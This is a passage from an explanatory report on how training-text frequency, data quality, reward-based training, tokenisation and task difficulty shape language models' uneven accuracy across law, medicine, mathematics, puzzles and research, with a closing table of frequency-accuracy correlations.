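These results fit the frequency explanation, but the study did not count cases in a training corpus, and some questions were harder to answer for cases from lower courts. For example, a citation shows that a case comes from the Supreme Court, whereas a district court case could come from any of 94 courts. The models also did worst on cases from the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., which lawyers generally consider the most influential of the appeals courts. A court's reputation may therefore be a poor proxy for how much text there is about its cases.

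Frequency does not explain the models' performance on harder legal questions. The models did no better than guessing when asked whether two Supreme Court cases agreed. They were wrong about half the time, even though the Supreme Court is probably the best-covered court in any corpus.

*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* describes a similar gap in law, where models do well on bar exams but often make errors about local statutes, lower-court procedure and rarely cited cases. The survey draws on earlier studies, so it does not establish how large the gap is in late-2026 models.

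### Rare words and AI judges

Developers often use language models as judges, for example to decide whether a request to a chatbot is safe. *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges on requests that used unfamiliar terms, with and without a short explanation of each term. It estimated how familiar a request was from how often the request's rarest word appeared in a large sample of web text. The explanations changed the judges' verdicts more often when that word was rarer.

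Explanations raised the judges' average F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, by 0.06 on English requests about words and events from after July 2024. But they gave no consistent benefit on requests in French, Arabic, Japanese and Korean, probably because most of the judges could already interpret the regional terms.

Word frequency can also mislead when a common phrase gains a new meaning. "Learn Chinese" has become a taunt aimed at underperforming athletes, implying they will have to play in China. Both words are very common, and no judge changed its verdict after receiving the explanation. Alloula and colleagues conclude that word frequency is an important influence on the judges' sensitivity, but not the only one.

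### Plentiful text of poor quality

More text can make a model worse if the text is wrong. Jia and colleagues searched training corpora for 12 disputed medical claims. For each claim, they estimated what share of the documents that took a side supported it. In Dolma, that share was 66% for magnet therapy for arthritis and 61% for a link between fluoride and cancer. None of the three models with open corpora rejected either claim.

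The share of supporting documents predicted the models' answers better than their number did. About 46,000 documents in Dolma supported a link between vaccines and autism, compared with 5,000 for a link between fluoride and cancer, but the 46,000 were only 31% of the documents that took a side on the vaccine claim. A simple count of medical documents would not show this, and a correlation across only 12 claims might not either.

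Plentiful text can also lack the information a question requires. In *Cross-Care*, Chen, Gallifant and colleagues (2024) counted how often 89 diseases appeared near words for ethnic groups and genders in the Pile. They compared these counts with the probabilities that models trained on the Pile gave to sentences saying that patients with a disease are usually from a particular group. For 15 of the diseases, they also had official US rates.

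The models' rankings of the groups barely correlated with the official rates. They matched the Pile's rankings somewhat better, especially for gender, but the top-ranked ethnic group often differed. The correlations were no higher for diseases that appear often in the Pile. More mentions of a disease evidently don't help if few of them include information about who gets it, which is another effect of reporting bias.

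The comparison probably makes the models look worse than they were. The official figures are rates, and Indigenous Americans often have the highest. But the test sentences were about who the patients usually are, and in a mostly white country the largest number of patients may be white even when another group has a higher rate, so a model's ranking could be correct and still differ from the official one. The counts also didn't separate mentions of white people from mentions of white blood cells.

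### Rewards for checkable answers

Post-training could create gaps unrelated to the corpus. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer, which is usually possible in mathematics and code but not for a legal argument or a choice of research topic. The size of this effect depends partly on whether this training gives a model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more reliably.

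To find out, researchers compare a model before and after reinforcement learning and allow several attempts at each problem. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem in one independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts, called pass@k, is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 96% chance of at least one success in 64 attempts. According to *Primitives and Paths* (2026), the results of *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) followed this pattern. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base versions when given few attempts, but the base models often caught up when given many.

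*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports on 29 school problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter language model for mathematics answered wrongly before reinforcement learning and correctly afterwards. The base version solved 23.5% of them in a single random attempt and all 29 within 64 attempts. Some of those successes may have been lucky, since only the final number had to be right. In a longer training run, accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8% after an apparent plateau, which the paper describes as a modest gain in reasoning.

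Pretraining appears to limit what rewards can achieve. In the *Select and Improve* (2026) experiments, most of the improvement came from choosing better among strategies in the pretraining data, and no new reasoning patterns appeared. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), Shen, Li and colleagues found that models with longer pretraining improved faster under reinforcement learning and reached higher final performance in both chess and mathematics.

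Training with rewards can give a model new abilities under some conditions. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports gains that remained even when models had 128 attempts per problem, but only when pretraining had covered the task thinly and the practice problems were just beyond what the model could already do. Earlier studies that found no such gains had used mathematics and code, which pretraining covers well. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), which surveys both sides of this debate, finds that new abilities appear most reliably when answers can be checked and the base model succeeds some of the time.

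Even if rewards only amplify existing abilities, they can produce a large gap between domains. Suppose two domains have the same amount of training text, and a base model solves 5% of the problems in each. If developers can check answers in only one of them, reinforcement learning might raise accuracy in that domain to 90% while the other stays at 5%. None of these studies compares a checkable domain with an uncheckable one that is equally common in the corpus, so the size of the effect in real models is unknown.

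Alloula and colleagues' judges give a clearer example of behaviour that probably comes from post-training. When the researchers changed the definition of "unsafe", the judges should have changed more than 15% of their verdicts but changed only about 5%. They adapted more than twice as well when they used the same definitions to sort requests into "category 1" and "category 2", with no mention of safety. The corpus and the requests were the same in both cases, so how often such requests appear in the corpus cannot explain the difference. The researchers attribute it to the judges' safety training.

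### Tokenisation and difficulty

Tokenisation also affects some tasks more than others, as GPT-5's errors in long sums showed. It might contribute to the low scores on phonology, because a model receives tokens instead of sounds, but Arčon and colleagues did not test this. Training two models on the same corpus with different tokenisers would show how much of a gap comes from tokenisation.

The effect of difficulty is harder to isolate because difficulty tends to vary with frequency. The look-up program for diseases does not learn from the frequency of text, yet it still fails on most of the rarest cases, which suggests that difficulty matters. The twelve base models all scored lower on science than on social science, which also suggests an effect of difficulty, although their corpora may have had a similar balance of subjects, in which case frequency could explain the shared gap.

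### New puzzles and familiar research

ARC-AGI-3 tests models on interactive puzzles that are new to them, so the puzzles should have been absent from their training text. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that when the test launched in March 2026, people could solve all of its environments, while leading models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, according to *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026). That run used a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models, and on the standard setup the model scored 70.3%.

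A model can therefore succeed in a domain without training on its particular problems. The corpus also cannot explain the difference of nearly 30 points between the two setups, since both used the same model. But training text may still have contributed to the rise since March. A corpus may demonstrate in many other contexts how to explore an unfamiliar game and work out its rules. Developers may also have added similar games to later training, since success in a puzzle is easy to check and such games are therefore well suited to reinforcement learning.

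Research is almost the opposite case, because text about it is plentiful but its quality is hard to check. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Epoch AI, 2026) tested six recent models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two were roughly level on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks.

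The amount of text about research is clearly not enough by itself to make a model good at research, and one possible reason is that little of that text is relevant. Published papers present the findings that their authors chose and usually leave out the ones they considered and dropped, so a corpus of papers contains few examples of researchers making that choice. Models may also do poorly at research because it lacks an automatic check, or simply because it is difficult. Comparing puzzles with research cannot separate these explanations, since the two differ in all of these ways at once.

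### How much of a gap frequency can explain

The squared correlation between frequency and accuracy is the share of the variation in accuracy that a linear fit on frequency accounts for. For rank correlations, the same applies to the ranks of accuracy and frequency.

| Comparison | Correlation | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|
| Nine branches of linguistics, GPT-4o | 0.715 | 51% |
| Nine branches of linguistics, Llama 3.3 | 0.045 | 0.2% |
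| 100 languages, GPT-4o | 0.734 | 54% |
| 100 languages, Gemma 3 | 0.598 | 36% |
| Medical abbreviations, range across models | 0.56 to 0.72 | 31% to 52% |

Difficulty and other confounds can make these shares too high, and poor counts can make them too low, so they are not strict limits. Frequency explains an estimated third to half of the differences in accuracy for names, abbreviations and the grammar of particular languages. It probably explains a similar share for simple facts about court cases, though nobody has checked this against a corpus.

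Frequency matters in diagnosis, but it probably explains a smaller part of the gap. Adding text improves accuracy, yet large models and a program with a profile of every disease both fail on most of the rarest cases. The amount of text explains very little when the text is misleading or omits the relevant information, as with fluoride or the groups most affected by a disease.

In mathematics, code and puzzles, a model needs enough pretraining text to solve problems occasionally. After that, training with rewards can raise its accuracy substantially without any change to the pretraining corpus, so the amount of text becomes a poor guide to the remaining gaps between domains. For open-ended work, such as choosing the key findings of a study, there is no estimate of how much relevant text exists. Making one would require counting the passages in which people weigh several findings and explain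 their choice.
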